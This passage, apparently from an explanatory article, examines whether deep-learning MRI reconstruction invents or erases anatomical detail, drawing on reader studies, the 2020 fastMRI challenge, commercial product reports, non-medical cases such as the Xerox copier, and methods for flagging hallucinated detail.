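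**Adversarial training** replaces the random noise with the most harmful noise available. For each training image, the software searches for the small disturbance that most damages the current network's output, then adjusts the network to do better on that disturbance, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for network parameters θ that minimize the average of

max ‖f_θ(Ax + e) − x‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ η

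Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and it protects only against disturbances that the attack can find. Classifiers need such defences, but Genzel and colleagues found that training with plain random noise seemed to be enough for reconstruction. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Darestani and colleagues discuss, instead searched for the small features that a network is most likely to lose.

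**Hybrids** combine a network with an older method. The best-known early proposal is ACID, from *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, which works in a loop:

1. A trained network turns the measurements into a first image.
2. A compressed-sensing step removes content that does not fit a sparse description.
3. The forward operator computes the measurements that this image would have produced.
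4. The software subtracts them from the real measurements, leaving the part of the data that the image does not explain.
5. The network reconstructs a small correction from that remainder and adds it to the image, and the loop returns to step 2.

The team built ACID around three networks that had failed in the 2020 test, Ell 50, DAGAN and AUTOMAP, and repeated the tests. They ran its loop for 100 rounds on CT and 300 on MRI. ACID recovered the words "CAN U SEE IT", which Ell 50 had lost, and the letters survived attacks on the whole loop. Extra measurements now improved the image instead of making it worse. Removing the network, the sparse step or the repetition made the results clearly worse.

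These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The team tested 23 cases, many of them altered versions of the same few images, and tuned two settings case by case, with one setting ranging from 0.01 to 60. They judged quality partly with scores that require the true image, which a hospital would not have when choosing its own settings.

### The same diagnosis from a quarter of the data

Clinicians care less about worst-case noise than about whether a radiologist would reach the same diagnosis. An interchangeability study tests this by checking whether readers' findings vary more when one kind of image replaces another than they would anyway.

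The best-known example, from 2020, used knee scans accelerated fourfold and a network from the fastMRI project of New York University and Facebook, now Meta. According to Meta AI's *fastMRI breakthrough shows AI accelerated MRIs interchangeable with slow traditional MRIs*, six specialist radiologists read two sets of images for each of 108 patients. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, reports no significant differences between their evaluations of the two sets. All six also rated the accelerated images as better quality.

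The researchers had simulated the fast scans by deleting data from full ones. This ensured that the patient had not moved between the two images being compared, but a hospital using the method would collect less data from the start. In *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023) therefore had the scanner itself collect less data. The study covered 170 patients, according to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*, and again used six radiologists. The learned method at 4x acceleration nearly halved the scan time of a conventional protocol at 2x. The radiologists made equivalent diagnoses with both and rated the learned method's images higher for quality.

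These are much better tests than SSIM, but they are too small to rule out rare errors. If the software hid a serious finding in one patient in 1,000, a study of 108 patients would have about a 90% chance of including no such patient. Agreement between two images also doesn't show that either is right.

Surgery can provide an independent check on what radiologists see in a scan, because a surgeon who puts a camera into the knee sees the injury directly. Radiology Business' *Deep learning reconstruction enables 5-minute MRI scans* describes a test in which seven radiologists read the scans of 124 adults who had had this operation. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, gives accuracy by type of injury for another report of highly accelerated knee scans. Readers caught every tear of the cruciate ligaments, 90% of tears in the medial (inner) meniscus and 76% of those in the lateral (outer)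 one. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.72. The network did not necessarily cause the missed lateral tears, since radiologists also miss some on conventional scans. Conventional scans of the same knees would be needed to tell whether it did.

The defenders also point out that a slow scan can still produce a poor image, because the patient has to lie still throughout. Lyo and colleagues list children, claustrophobic patients and the critically ill among those who struggle to do this, and note that a shorter scan might spare some patients sedation or anaesthesia. Ruff, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols*, studied people scanned within 48 hours of brain tumour surgery, who may move during a long scan or be unable to finish it. For such patients, the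 realistic alternative to a learned reconstruction may be a blurred image or no image at all.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Neither team counted the examinations that would have failed without a faster scan, and Lyo and colleagues' readers noticed slightly more motion in some of the learned images.

### Cleared products and what their ratings measure

Both teams used Siemens software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. For clearance, the manufacturer generally has to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, with the same intended use and no new safety problem. This often involves measurements on test objects and sample images, and usually no clinical trial. Clearance does not require a published rate of false or missing features. It does fit the defenders' own standard, which is comparison with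 what hospitals already use.

Most published studies of these products ask readers how good the images look. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because a false detail can look sharp, and a network that removes a faint lesion along with the noise may score higher. Several studies also have co-authors who work for the manufacturers. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) has a co-author employed by Siemens, and *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences* (Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues, 2026) has one employed by Subtle Medical, which sells a rival product.

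Lyo and colleagues showed four neuroradiologists 113 pairs of sequences, one conventional and one learned, without saying which was which. On a scale where 3 meant no preference and 5 a strong preference for the learned version, the average was 3.56 overall and 3.33 for diagnostic quality. The readers agreed little with one another, with intraclass correlations from 0.06 to 0.33, where values near 1 mean matching scores.

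This disagreement does not establish that the two kinds of image are functionally equivalent, although the team reads it as a sign that they are. Scores bunched around the midpoint can lower the correlation, as the team notes, but it can also be low because readers notice different real differences. The comments included praise for the learned images for showing small veins more clearly, and a note that grey and white matter were harder to tell apart, which could matter in epilepsy. To establish equivalence, researchers normally fix the largest difference they would tolerate and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. The team saw no clear case of hidden disease, though some colleagues at the hospital still prefer to mix conventional and learned sequences in one examination.

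Agreement on diagnosis can be much higher than agreement on image quality. In *Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction*, a study of 60 people, kappa was 0.92 to 1.00 for internal knee injuries and 0.58 to 0.98 for cartilage defects, which are often small and faint.

More was at stake in the brain surgery study, where the raters judged whether any tumour remained. Ruff and colleagues compared Deep Resolve Boost with conventional images in 33 patients. Mean SSIM between the two was at least 0.98 for every sequence type, and the four raters preferred the learned set as a whole in more than 90% of their judgements. But on the weaker of two scanner types, the neurosurgeon saw remaining tumour on the learned images only in four cases, the radiation oncologist in two, the neuro-oncologist in one and the neuroradiologist in none.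 No rater saw tumour only on the conventional images.

The study had no independent check to establish whether the learned images revealed tumour that the others missed or suggested tumour that was not there. The two sets also came from separate scans, with different T1 sequences on that scanner, so the network may not explain the whole difference. For that scanner, agreement on image quality was low for both versions, at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W). The software's training data came from volunteers, and Ruff and colleagues do not mention any recent surgical patients among them.

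Deppe and colleagues instead used the speed to seek finer images in almost the same scan time. Three readers rated the knee scans made with learned reconstruction about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher out of 5 than those made without it. The two kinds of scan came from separate groups of 75 patients, and Deppe and colleagues state that they did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

Their main reported gain, finer resolution, came only partly from the scanner's measurements. Pixels in most of the finished images were half as wide, 0.2 mm instead of 0.4 mm, but the scanner had not measured twice as finely. In the sagittal (side-view) sequence, the settings give 368 points along the main axis, down from 448, and about 331 along the other, up from 269. Software supplied the rest of the finer grid. The scanner did measure thinner slices, at 2.5 mm instead of 3 mm.

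### What the defenders concede to the kernel argument

None of these results removes the limit set by the null space, and the defenders do not claim that they do. Genzel and colleagues ran into this limit when they changed which measurements the scan kept. Their main knee test sampled k-space along lines radiating from the centre and kept about 17% of the data. The pattern from the fastMRI challenge, a public competition, skipped parallel lines instead and kept about 23%. Although the second scan had more data, small disturbances now produced false lines in the images with both TV and a network. The team's explanation is that the parallel pattern leaves vertical features closer to the null space.

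The hardest images in Darestani and colleagues' study fit the same explanation. An unusually large share of their signal was in fine detail, which is recorded in the part of k-space that a fast scan mostly skips, and every method did badly on them.

ACID's loop can remove only errors that show up in the measurements. For the rest, the team makes a stronger assumption, that a well-designed and well-trained network will already have recovered the null-space part of the image. That may be reasonable for patients who resemble the training set, but it is in doubt for an unusual patient. If the network gets that part wrong, no number of rounds will correct it.

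Patricia Johnson, the lead researcher of the 2023 knee study, discusses tenfold acceleration in *Patricia Johnson on deep learning MRI aesthetics and building confidence*, an interview from CAI2R, New York University's imaging research centre. Johnson can imagine it for screening or where abnormalities are large, but does not think it feasible for a small tear of the meniscus, because "there's just not enough data there".

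## Whether a reader can see the error

When a fast scan collects too little data to show a small tear, an older method tends to return a blurred or streaky picture, which the radiologist knows to treat with care. A network may return a clean picture from the same data. Both sides accept that the null space exists, but they disagree first about whether a trained reader would notice a false detail. Defenders of the networks point to the knee studies, in which radiologists reached the same diagnosis from a quarter of the data. The mathematicians reply that the most dangerous errors look like ordinary anatomy, so a reader has no reason to question them.

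### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition that provides some of the clearest evidence. The organizers, from Facebook and New York University, released thousands of brain scans for training. They then deleted most of the k-space data from 894 others and asked research groups to reconstruct the images. Eight groups made 19 submissions. Two tracks, at 4x and 8x acceleration, used scans from Siemens machines, as did the training data. A transfer track, at 4x, used scans from General Electric and Philips machines, which the networks had not been trained on.

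In the 2019 contest, on knee scans, every entry had begun to miss disease at 8x. Radiologists in that contest were asked about overall image quality. For 2020, the organizers asked how well each image showed the patient's abnormality. They used SSIM to choose three finalists per track, and a neuroradiologist picked six scans for each track, 18 in all. The scans showed tumours, strokes, the after-effects of surgery and normal ageing, with subtler disease at 4x and more obvious disease at 8x. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then ranked the finalists' versions of each scan without knowing which team had made them.

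A dash in the last column means only that the published examples of false detail include none from that team in that track.

| Track | Team | Mean SSIM | Mean rank (1 is best) | Published example of false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | — |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | Blood vessels |
| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | Blood vessels |
| 8x | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | — |
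| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | A fluid-filled cleft |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | — |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | — |
| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | — |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | A sulcus or large vessel |

At 4x the readers often saw little difference between the finalists. At 8x and on the transfer track, several said none of the images would be acceptable in a clinic.

The false details were specific pieces of anatomy. In one 4x image, Neurospin's network added a vessel that the patient did not have, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal nearby. In an 8x image, ATB's network added a bright line that resembled a cleft of cerebrospinal fluid and blurred the edges of a tumour-like mass. ResoNNance's network added what looked like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel. Some networks instead turned a real abnormality into a normal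 structure.

In at least one example, a network seems to have created an artefact at an intermediate stage, which its later layers then reshaped into something like normal anatomy. An odd streak would have warned a reader that something had gone wrong, but the final image contained the error without that warning.

All of these images had high SSIM scores. The version with the highest SSIM also got the best rank from the radiologists in 16 of the 18 cases, so the score was of some use. But it penalized differences that no clinician cares about. A team called HungryGrads lost about 0.3 points of SSIM because it set the air around the head to almost pure black, where the reference images had faint noise. An entrant in the 2019 contest had even built a separate model to put background noise back in. A false vessel, by contrast, covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the average. All five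 finalist teams had also trained their networks on SSIM or a close variant, so their high scores partly reflect that training.

The radiologists could find a false vessel by comparing each reconstruction with the fully sampled scan beside it. A radiologist in a hospital gets only the reconstruction, where a false vessel may not stand out among the many real ones. If the vessel looks normal, the radiologist has little reason to order another scan to check it. Muckley and colleagues regard false detail as especially harmful when it imitates normal anatomy, because it may cover up something abnormal.

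The challenge does not give an error rate, because the organizers did not count hallucinations and knew of no automated method for counting them at the time. Six radiologists looking at 18 scans can show that such errors happen, even among finalists and even at 4x acceleration, where knee readers had found fast and slow scans interchangeable. The contest is also six years old and simulated its fast scans by deleting data, so evidence about current practice has to come from products that hospitals use.

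### Artefacts and hallucinations in a commercial product

Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (*American Journal of Neuroradiology*, 2025) found new artefacts in 84.8% of sequences accelerated with Deep Resolve Boost. According to the passages that Iagaru and colleagues quote, 95.7% of sequences still looked at least as good as the standard version. Existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The outlines of some regions, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum, were also less clear with the software.

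Iagaru and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but Hakim and colleagues counted artefacts, meaning any feature of the image that did not come from the body. Many artefacts look like faults. Muckley and colleagues saw horizontal bands across 8x images. Lyo and colleagues describe vertical bands that appear only with learned reconstruction, and they suspect that sharper images also make ordinary artefacts easier to see. Their four readers had almost no preference between the two kinds of scan on artefacts, with an average score of 3.06 on the scale where 3 meant no preference. A radiologist who knows about the bands is unlikely to mistake one for a tumour.

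The false signals in the temporal lobes, which Hakim and colleagues illustrate with two patients, are more serious because they could have been mistaken for disease. The same images were slightly better overall than the standard ones, with less noise, so their general quality did not indicate a problem. The radiologists needed other sequences, including high-resolution 3D images, to rule out lesions. The quoted figures do not show how many of the sequences with new artefacts contained such false signals.

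*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed example from the same product. A 30-year-old man with hip pain had two scans in one session. The conventional sequence took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The accelerated sequence took 2 minutes 3 seconds and showed cartilage peeling away from the head of the thigh bone, along with a more diffuse cartilage defect.

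Radiologists often check a doubtful finding by looking at the neighbouring slices, since random noise rarely repeats in the same place. That check would have failed here, because the defect appeared in at least eleven consecutive images. Only the conventional scan revealed the error, and a hospital that adopts the fast protocol to save time would not normally take one.

Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional scan as the truth but report no operation that confirmed it. The accelerated scan used much smaller pixels (0.24 by 0.27 mm, against 0.44 by 0.63 mm), so in principle it could have shown damage that the conventional scan missed. This is unlikely, because the defect it showed was extensive and the joint otherwise looked healthy, but images from a surgeon's camera would have been better evidence than a second scan.

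### Why a clean image is weak evidence

People tend to judge these products by how clear the pictures are. UCLA Radiology (2025), describing its own use of Deep Resolve, says the images are "as clear — or clearer" than those from slower scans. The manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, is more careful. It explains that Deep Resolve Boost has to remove noise while staying consistent with the raw data, so it tends to smooth regions that would look very noisy with conventional methods. The company warns that this smoothness can mislead radiologists and technologists who trained on conventional images. In an older scan, visible grain shows the reader where the data are poor. Software that smooths the grain away removes that sign without improving the data.

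A cleaner image can also help a reader, because removing noise may reveal real lesions that it hid. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* describes a study by Sebastian Altmann and colleagues in Mainz, in which learned reconstruction improved the detection of fresh strokes compared with conventional MRI. But an additional lesion in the cleaner image looks the same to a reader whether the software revealed it or created it, so the strength of this result depends on how the researchers confirm that the additional lesions are real.

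Requiring images to look realistic can increase their average error. If half of all patients are (9,1) and half are (1,9), the machine that measures only the sum of two pixels gives a reading of 10 for every patient. The answer with the smallest average squared error is (5,5), which has a squared error of 32 for every patient. It resembles no real patient, so a reader could tell that something is missing. A method whose images have to look real must return either (9,1) or (1,9). It will be exactly right half the time and have a squared error of 128 the other half. Its average error is therefore 64, twice that of (5,5), and a reader can't tell from the image whether it is wrong.

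A compromise is possible. A method that returns (7,3) or (3,7) at random has an average error of 40, and its images look more like patients than (5,5) does but less than (9,1). Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved the general rule in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018). For a permitted average error D, they defined

P(D) = the smallest possible d(real images, outputs), among all methods whose average error is at most D

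where d measures how much the whole collection of outputs differs from the whole collection of real images. It ignores whether each output matches its own patient. Blau and Michaeli showed that P can only stay level or fall as D rises, so a method at the limit can make its images more realistic only by accepting more error. For squared error, perfect realism need never cost more than the doubling in the example. When the measurements determine the image completely, it costs nothing. Iagaru and colleagues read the result as suggesting that the pursuit of realistic images raises the risk of hallucination.

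Some training methods optimize directly for this kind of realism. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and another is trained to generate images that the first classifies as real. Heckel and colleagues point out that the generated images do not necessarily agree with the measurements, and that some designs add a correction step for this reason. The correction cannot fix errors in the null space.

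Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have a rare condition that makes them (1,9), and the other 950 are (9,1). A method that must produce the two kinds of image in the same proportions has to draw about 50 images with the bright spot on the right, but the sum doesn't show which patients should get them. If the method assigns them at random, on average between 47 and 48 will go to ordinary patients, and the same number of unusual patients will get an ordinary image. The 1,000 images will look realistic as a set, but nearly all of those showing the rare feature will be of patients who don't have it.

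A network trained to make its output match a set of images can add or remove signs of disease if that set contains too many or too few cases. Joseph Paul Cohen, Margaux Luck and Sina Honari showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained networks to turn one type of brain MRI image, FLAIR, into another, T1. When they biased the T1 training examples towards healthy brains, the network removed tumours from the images of patients who had them. When they biased the examples towards tumours, it added tumours to images of healthy brains, and in both cases the output looked like a believable scan.

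The team chose the bias deliberately, and translating one finished image into another is a different task from reconstructing an image from k-space. The experiment shows how a training objective can create or erase a tumour, but it does not estimate how often this happens in scanners. Avoiding GANs does not prevent all such errors. The finalists in the 2020 challenge trained their networks to match each patient's own full scan, and some of those networks still drew vessels that did not exist.

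Another kind of error is too small to see in any single image but is present in all of them. Haller and Hedderich (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, warn that slight changes in contrast could bias measurements of brain volume when doctors compare a new scan with older control scans. If new software shifted the apparent edge of the brain by a tenth of a pixel, no single image would look wrong, but a clinic that tracks dementia by measuring shrinkage might record a change that came from the software.

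### A copier and a guitar

Two cases outside medicine show how people notice errors like these. In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, found that Xerox copiers were changing numbers in scanned documents. On one building plan, three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres all came out labelled 14.13, in crisp, correctly aligned digits.

The copier's compression software, which used no learned model, looked for small patches of the page that resembled one another, stored one of them, and reused it wherever a similar patch occurred. When the match was too loose, the software replaced a slightly rough picture of the right digit with a clean picture of the wrong one. Ordinary compression would have left a smudge, which a reader might have questioned. The fault was discovered because a room that was plainly larger on the plan had the same printed area as a smaller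 one. Kriesel could then compare the scan with the paper. The layout of a column of invoice amounts would not have revealed the error, and an office that had shredded its originals could not have checked.

In the other case, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph in September 2026 of a bass guitar they had recovered more than three years after its theft. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, the post described the instrument as a Fender worth $4,299. But the guitar in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the valuation, and one put the price at $600.

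A police employee thought the photograph of the Fender guitar was too blurry and sharpened it with an AI tool, which drew a Squier logo on the headstock. After RNZ asked about the post, police deleted it and confirmed that they had used AI, which the Otago Daily Times also reported in *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. Police policy requires staff to label AI-generated material unless there is a clear operational reason not to. The image was used for publicity, not as evidence in a trial, where courts have their own rules for enhanced images.

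The commenters noticed that the picture and the caption contradicted each other, but they wrongly trusted the picture and blamed the caption. It took the manager of the music shop, who knew the actual instrument, to establish that the caption was right and the picture was wrong. If the tool had drawn a slightly different Fender logo, probably nobody would have said anything.

In all five cases below, people noticed the false detail because they had something else to compare it with. The detail itself did not look suspicious.

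| False detail | What exposed it | Whether this is normally available |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels and a sulcus in the 2020 challenge | The fully sampled scan | No, since the fast scan replaces it |
| Temporal-lobe signals in the Hakim study | Other sequences from the same examination | Often, if they do not share the error |
| Cartilage defect in a hip | A conventional scan in the same session | Rarely |
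| Room areas on a building plan | The drawn size of the rooms, then the paper original | Only if the numbers can be cross-checked and the paper survives |
| Logo on a recovered guitar | The price in the post, then the owner's knowledge | Only if a viewer knows the brands |

A radiologist has a fairly good chance of seeing an error in a multi-sequence brain examination, which usually includes several different pictures of the same tissue. This is a practical reason to mix conventional and learned sequences, as some of Lyo and colleagues' fellow clinicians prefer to do. Comparing sequences becomes a weaker check as a hospital accelerates more of the examination with the same software. Missing details are harder to catch than added ones, because a false lesion gives the radiologist a place to look in the other sequences and an erased lesion does not.

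We cannot use these cases to estimate how often readers miss an error, since each is known only because somebody noticed the error. Critics therefore cannot assume that missed errors are common, nor can defenders infer that they are rare from a shortage of published cases.

### The reader study that would settle the question

An experiment using existing full scans could directly measure whether radiologists can see reconstruction errors. Researchers would delete part of the data, reconstruct the images with current software, and have one panel of radiologists compare them with the full scans and mark every false or missing detail. A separate group of radiologists would then read the reconstructions as they do at work, with the patient's history and the other sequences but without the full scan. The researchers would point to some false structures and some genuine ones, and ask the readers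 how much they trusted each one.

The genuine structures matter because a suspicious reader could catch every false vessel by doubting all vessels. Readers who doubted 60% of the false structures and 5% of the genuine ones would clearly have some ability to tell them apart, whereas rates of 10% and 8% would mean that their review offered almost no protection. A test for missing details would compare how often one group of readers reported the lesion from the reconstruction alone with how often another group reported it from the full scan.

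That would show whether readers can see the errors, but not how many patients the errors harm. Measuring harm requires scans that are fast from the start and a check that doesn't depend on the scanner, such as surgery, a biopsy or a later examination. It also requires many more patients than the existing studies had. If researchers find no hidden lesions among 108 patients who have lesions, the true rate of hidden lesions could still be as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such patients with no hidden lesions. Setting a similar limit on invented lesions would take about 3,000 patients known to have no lesions.

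AuntMinnie's *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice* describes a larger study with a narrower aim, under way at several sites, which the New York University radiologist Michael Recht discusses. Radiologists from across the United States read the same cases with accelerated and standard reconstructions, to see whether they reach the same diagnosis, and they also rate image quality. If the diagnoses differ, the researchers will need surgical findings or follow-up to find out which image was right. If the diagnoses agree, the study will not reveal a false vessel that no reader thought worth mentioning.

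## Whether doubtful detail can be flagged without the true image

Without a full scan for comparison, an automatic check for false detail can use only the measurements, the reconstruction and scans of earlier patients. The simplest existing checks catch details that contradict the measurements. More ambitious ones look for errors in the null space, which do not affect the measurements, and depend on assumptions about what patients look like.

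### Comparing the image with the measurements

As the two-pixel example showed, a data-consistency check exposes (9,3) but passes (9,1). Passing still limits which details can be false. If the noise never exceeds ε, the true image and any reconstruction that passes both give measurements within ε of the recorded data. Iagaru and colleagues use this to show that a false detail can survive the check only if it changes the measurements by at most 2ε. The check therefore rules out any false detail that the scanner would have registered clearly. But it requires a value for ε, and they found no established one for accelerated MRI.

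### Maps of hallucinated detail

Bhadra and colleagues turned the split between measured and unmeasured content into a picture of where a reconstruction goes wrong. They use the pseudoinverse, written A⁺, which turns measurements into the minimum-norm image. For the two-pixel machine, it gives each pixel half of the sum. Any reconstruction x̂ then splits into two parts:

x̂ = A⁺A x̂ + (I − A⁺A) x̂

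The operator I leaves the image unchanged. The first part of x̂ is what the machine would register, and the second is the null-space part. For x̂ = (9,3), the parts are (6,6) and (3,−3).

The measurement-space hallucination map subtracts A⁺y, the minimum-norm image computed from the real data, from the first part. With a reading of 10, this gives (6,6) − (5,5) = (1,1), so both pixels are too bright by one. Computing the map does not require the true image, and a data-consistency step can remove the error.

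The null-space map compares the second part with the null-space part of the true image x:

(I − A⁺A) x̂ − (I − A⁺A) x

If the truth is (1,9), the map is (3,−3) − (−4,4) = (7,−7). The map can't be calculated from y without the true image, because every possible null-space part produces the same y. The formula also sets the map to zero wherever the reconstruction has no null-space content. The plain answer (5,5) therefore counts as free of hallucination, although it omits everything the machine did not measure.

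Developers can still use the null-space map on test scans for which they have the full image. Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains, with scans simulated at 3x acceleration. They compared it with total-variation minimization and an untrained network on 69 adult images and 69 images from children who had had epilepsy surgery. When they corrupted the measurements in a way that none of the methods allowed for, a false structure appeared in all three reconstructions of one scan. The structure showed up in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, which meant that it came from the corrupted data rather than the priors.

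The U-Net's median SSIM in the areas that the null-space maps marked was 0.84 on adults, compared with 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for the untrained network. On children it was 0.75, compared with 0.73 and 0.76, so the U-Net had lost its advantage. In one child's scan it also produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not. The children's scans came from different machines than the adults', so age and surgery may not explain the whole drop. The marked areas tended to fall in similar places from one image to the next, which suggests that a developer could at least warn readers about the regions where a method is prone to produce false detail.

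### Sampling many reconstructions

Another approach is to produce many reconstructions from the same measurements and see where they disagree. Diffusion models suit this because they start from random noise and can give a different image each time. The aim is to draw images from the posterior, which is the probability of each image given the data:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor is how well the image explains the measurements, and the second is the prior. In the population where 95 patients in 100 are (9,1) and five are (1,9), a perfect sampler given a sum of 10 would return (1,9) in about one of every 20 samples. The pixels would vary from sample to sample, and a map of that variance would show the reader that it is uncertain which side is bright. But the reader needs enough samples, because a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no (1,9).

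*High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes variance maps for ultrasound scans in which the probe skips some lines. The model's sampled reconstructions barely differ along the lines the probe recorded and differ more along the skipped ones. *QUTCC* (2025) gives an example from accelerated MRI that uses networks to predict a range of values for each pixel. Two such methods produced the same kind of false feature in a scan, but both also predicted high uncertainty at that spot. A radiologist would want that warning, but one image doesn't show that the methods give it reliably.

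The method fails when every sample relies on the same mistaken prior. If the training set contained no (1,9) patients, the sampler returns (9,1) every time. The variance is then zero, so the map shows the highest confidence for the patient whose reconstruction is wrong. The ultrasound researchers acknowledge that in unobserved regions their samples vary only in ways the model has learned, and may miss valid images unlike the training data. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such scores can present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

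A correct prior does not guarantee a correct spread either. At each denoising step, a sampler should consider every clean image that could underlie the current noisy one, which takes too much computation. Popular methods instead use a single average image or a bell-shaped spread around it. For an even mix of (9,1) and (1,9) patients, that average is (5,5), which is unrealistic. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compared these shortcuts with a calculation that approaches the true posterior as the number of training images grows. The shortcuts made the spread too narrow or too wide partway through denoising. Some then weighted the possible answers wrongly, or produced images that the measurements or the prior should have excluded. These failures occurred even with simple linear measurements and only one plausible answer, as long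 as the prior contained several distinct kinds of image.

Some of the reported doubt can also be spurious. Suppose the machine measures the sum of two values as 10, without noise, and the samples include (9,1) and (10,2). The second pair sums to 12, so the samples disagree partly about the sum, which the machine has already measured. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) calls this leakage and proposes separate scores for variation in the measured and unmeasured parts of k-space. With noisy data, some variation in the measured part is legitimate, up to the noise level. The paper does not test whether removing variation beyond that level helps clinicians.

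### Testing whether the prior fits the patient

Since a shared wrong prior defeats sampling, a useful check would ask whether the prior suits this patient at all. Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, do this from a single scan. They add random noise w to the measurements in one copy and subtract it in another:

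y⁺ = y + c·w and y⁻ = y − w/c

When w has the same statistics as the scanner's noise, the total noise in one copy is independent of the total noise in the other. In the MRI test, the chosen c made y⁻ twice as noisy as the original and y⁺ only about 15% noisier. The software reconstructs several images from each copy and measures how different the two groups look. They should look alike for a familiar kind of scan, but for an unfamiliar one, the prior tends to add different invented details to the images from the noisier copy.

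The team gave knee scans to a model trained on brain scans, and the model often drew the folds of a brain's surface into the knees. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of 50 reference brain scans fell below it. The alarm flagged all 50 knee scans at both 4x and 8x acceleration. It wrongly flagged 4% of new brain scans at 4x and none at 8x.

But a knee differs greatly from a brain, and the test gives one result for the whole image, so a small unexpected lesion in an otherwise ordinary brain is much harder to detect. In the team's experiment with a model trained on photographs of faces, the test flagged 87% of faces from artworks under mild blur but only 60% under heavy blur, which removes more of the detail that could conflict with the prior.

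Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, instead test specific assumptions that might be mistaken. The user proposes a departure from the training images, such as an extra bright spot, and the method estimates how much of it the data support. They applied this to telescope observations of M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, using a prior learned from physical simulations. The data for 5 and 6 April 2017 supported more extra emission than most simulated observations did, and the spot appeared southwest of the ring on all four observing days. A second test, of whether the ring was stretched into an ellipse, was inconclusive because the telescope's measurements are not very sensitive to that change.

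Their account of the limit also applies to medical scans. The data can show that a changed prior fits the measurements better, but not that the resulting changes in the null space are physically real. If a machine measures only the sum of two pixels, a reading of 14 is clear evidence against a prior that expects 10. But if the prior is wrong only about which pixel is brighter, no reading of the sum will reveal the error.

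### When a method must invent detail

Iagaru and colleagues ask whether a realistic patient without a given detail could have produced the same measurements. This is more exact than asking whether the image looks doubtful. Their theory covers any method Ψ, including one that returns several images, and any continuous forward operator with added noise.

They define a hallucination as "detail transfer". Let x be the true image and d a detail that it lacks. The method transfers d, at a size η, if x + d looks realistic and

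‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ η ≤ ‖Ψ(Ax + e) − x‖

for every noise e in some chosen set. At least one of those noises must also make the method return x + d exactly. In other words, the output stays close to the image with the false detail and away from the truth.

Suppose the method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the data, and η is at most half the size of d. The team proves that detail transfer then happens if and only if two conditions hold:

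- for some admissible noise, the method reconstructs x + d perfectly from measurements of x + d, and
- for every noise in a matching set, its error on x + d is at most η.

The matching set comes from rewriting the data. Measurements of x with noise e are identical to measurements of x + d with the noise

e′ = e − [A(x + d) − Ax]

The method receives the same numbers in both cases, so it returns the same image. If that image is within η of x + d, it must be at least ‖d‖ − η from x, and so at least η. For the two-pixel network, x is (1,9), d is (8,−8) and the output is (9,1). This output is exactly right for patients with a bright left pixel, but the network also returns it for the others, for whom it is wrong.

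Gottschling and colleagues had already shown that conditions of this kind are enough to cause hallucination. The new result is that they are also necessary, so a method that fails either condition for a given detail does not transfer it. Both conditions concern accuracy on x + d. A developer can therefore test them on known images, without having the true image of the patient being scanned.

The theory also limits how large a transferred detail can be. For each set of measurements y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y, allowing for noise. Its diameter is the distance between its two most different members. The largest diameter over all possible measurements is the worst-case kernel size:

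sup ‖x − x′‖ over realistic x and x′ and noises e and e′ with Ax + e = Ax′ + e′

A reconstruction that is realistic and consistent with the measurements lies in the same feasible set as the true image, so no transferred detail can be larger than the greatest distance between two images in that set. Suppose the measurement is a sum of 10. If patients' values can range from (9,1) to (1,9), the limit is 11.3. If anatomy restricted them to the range from (6,4) to (4,6), the limit would be 2.8.

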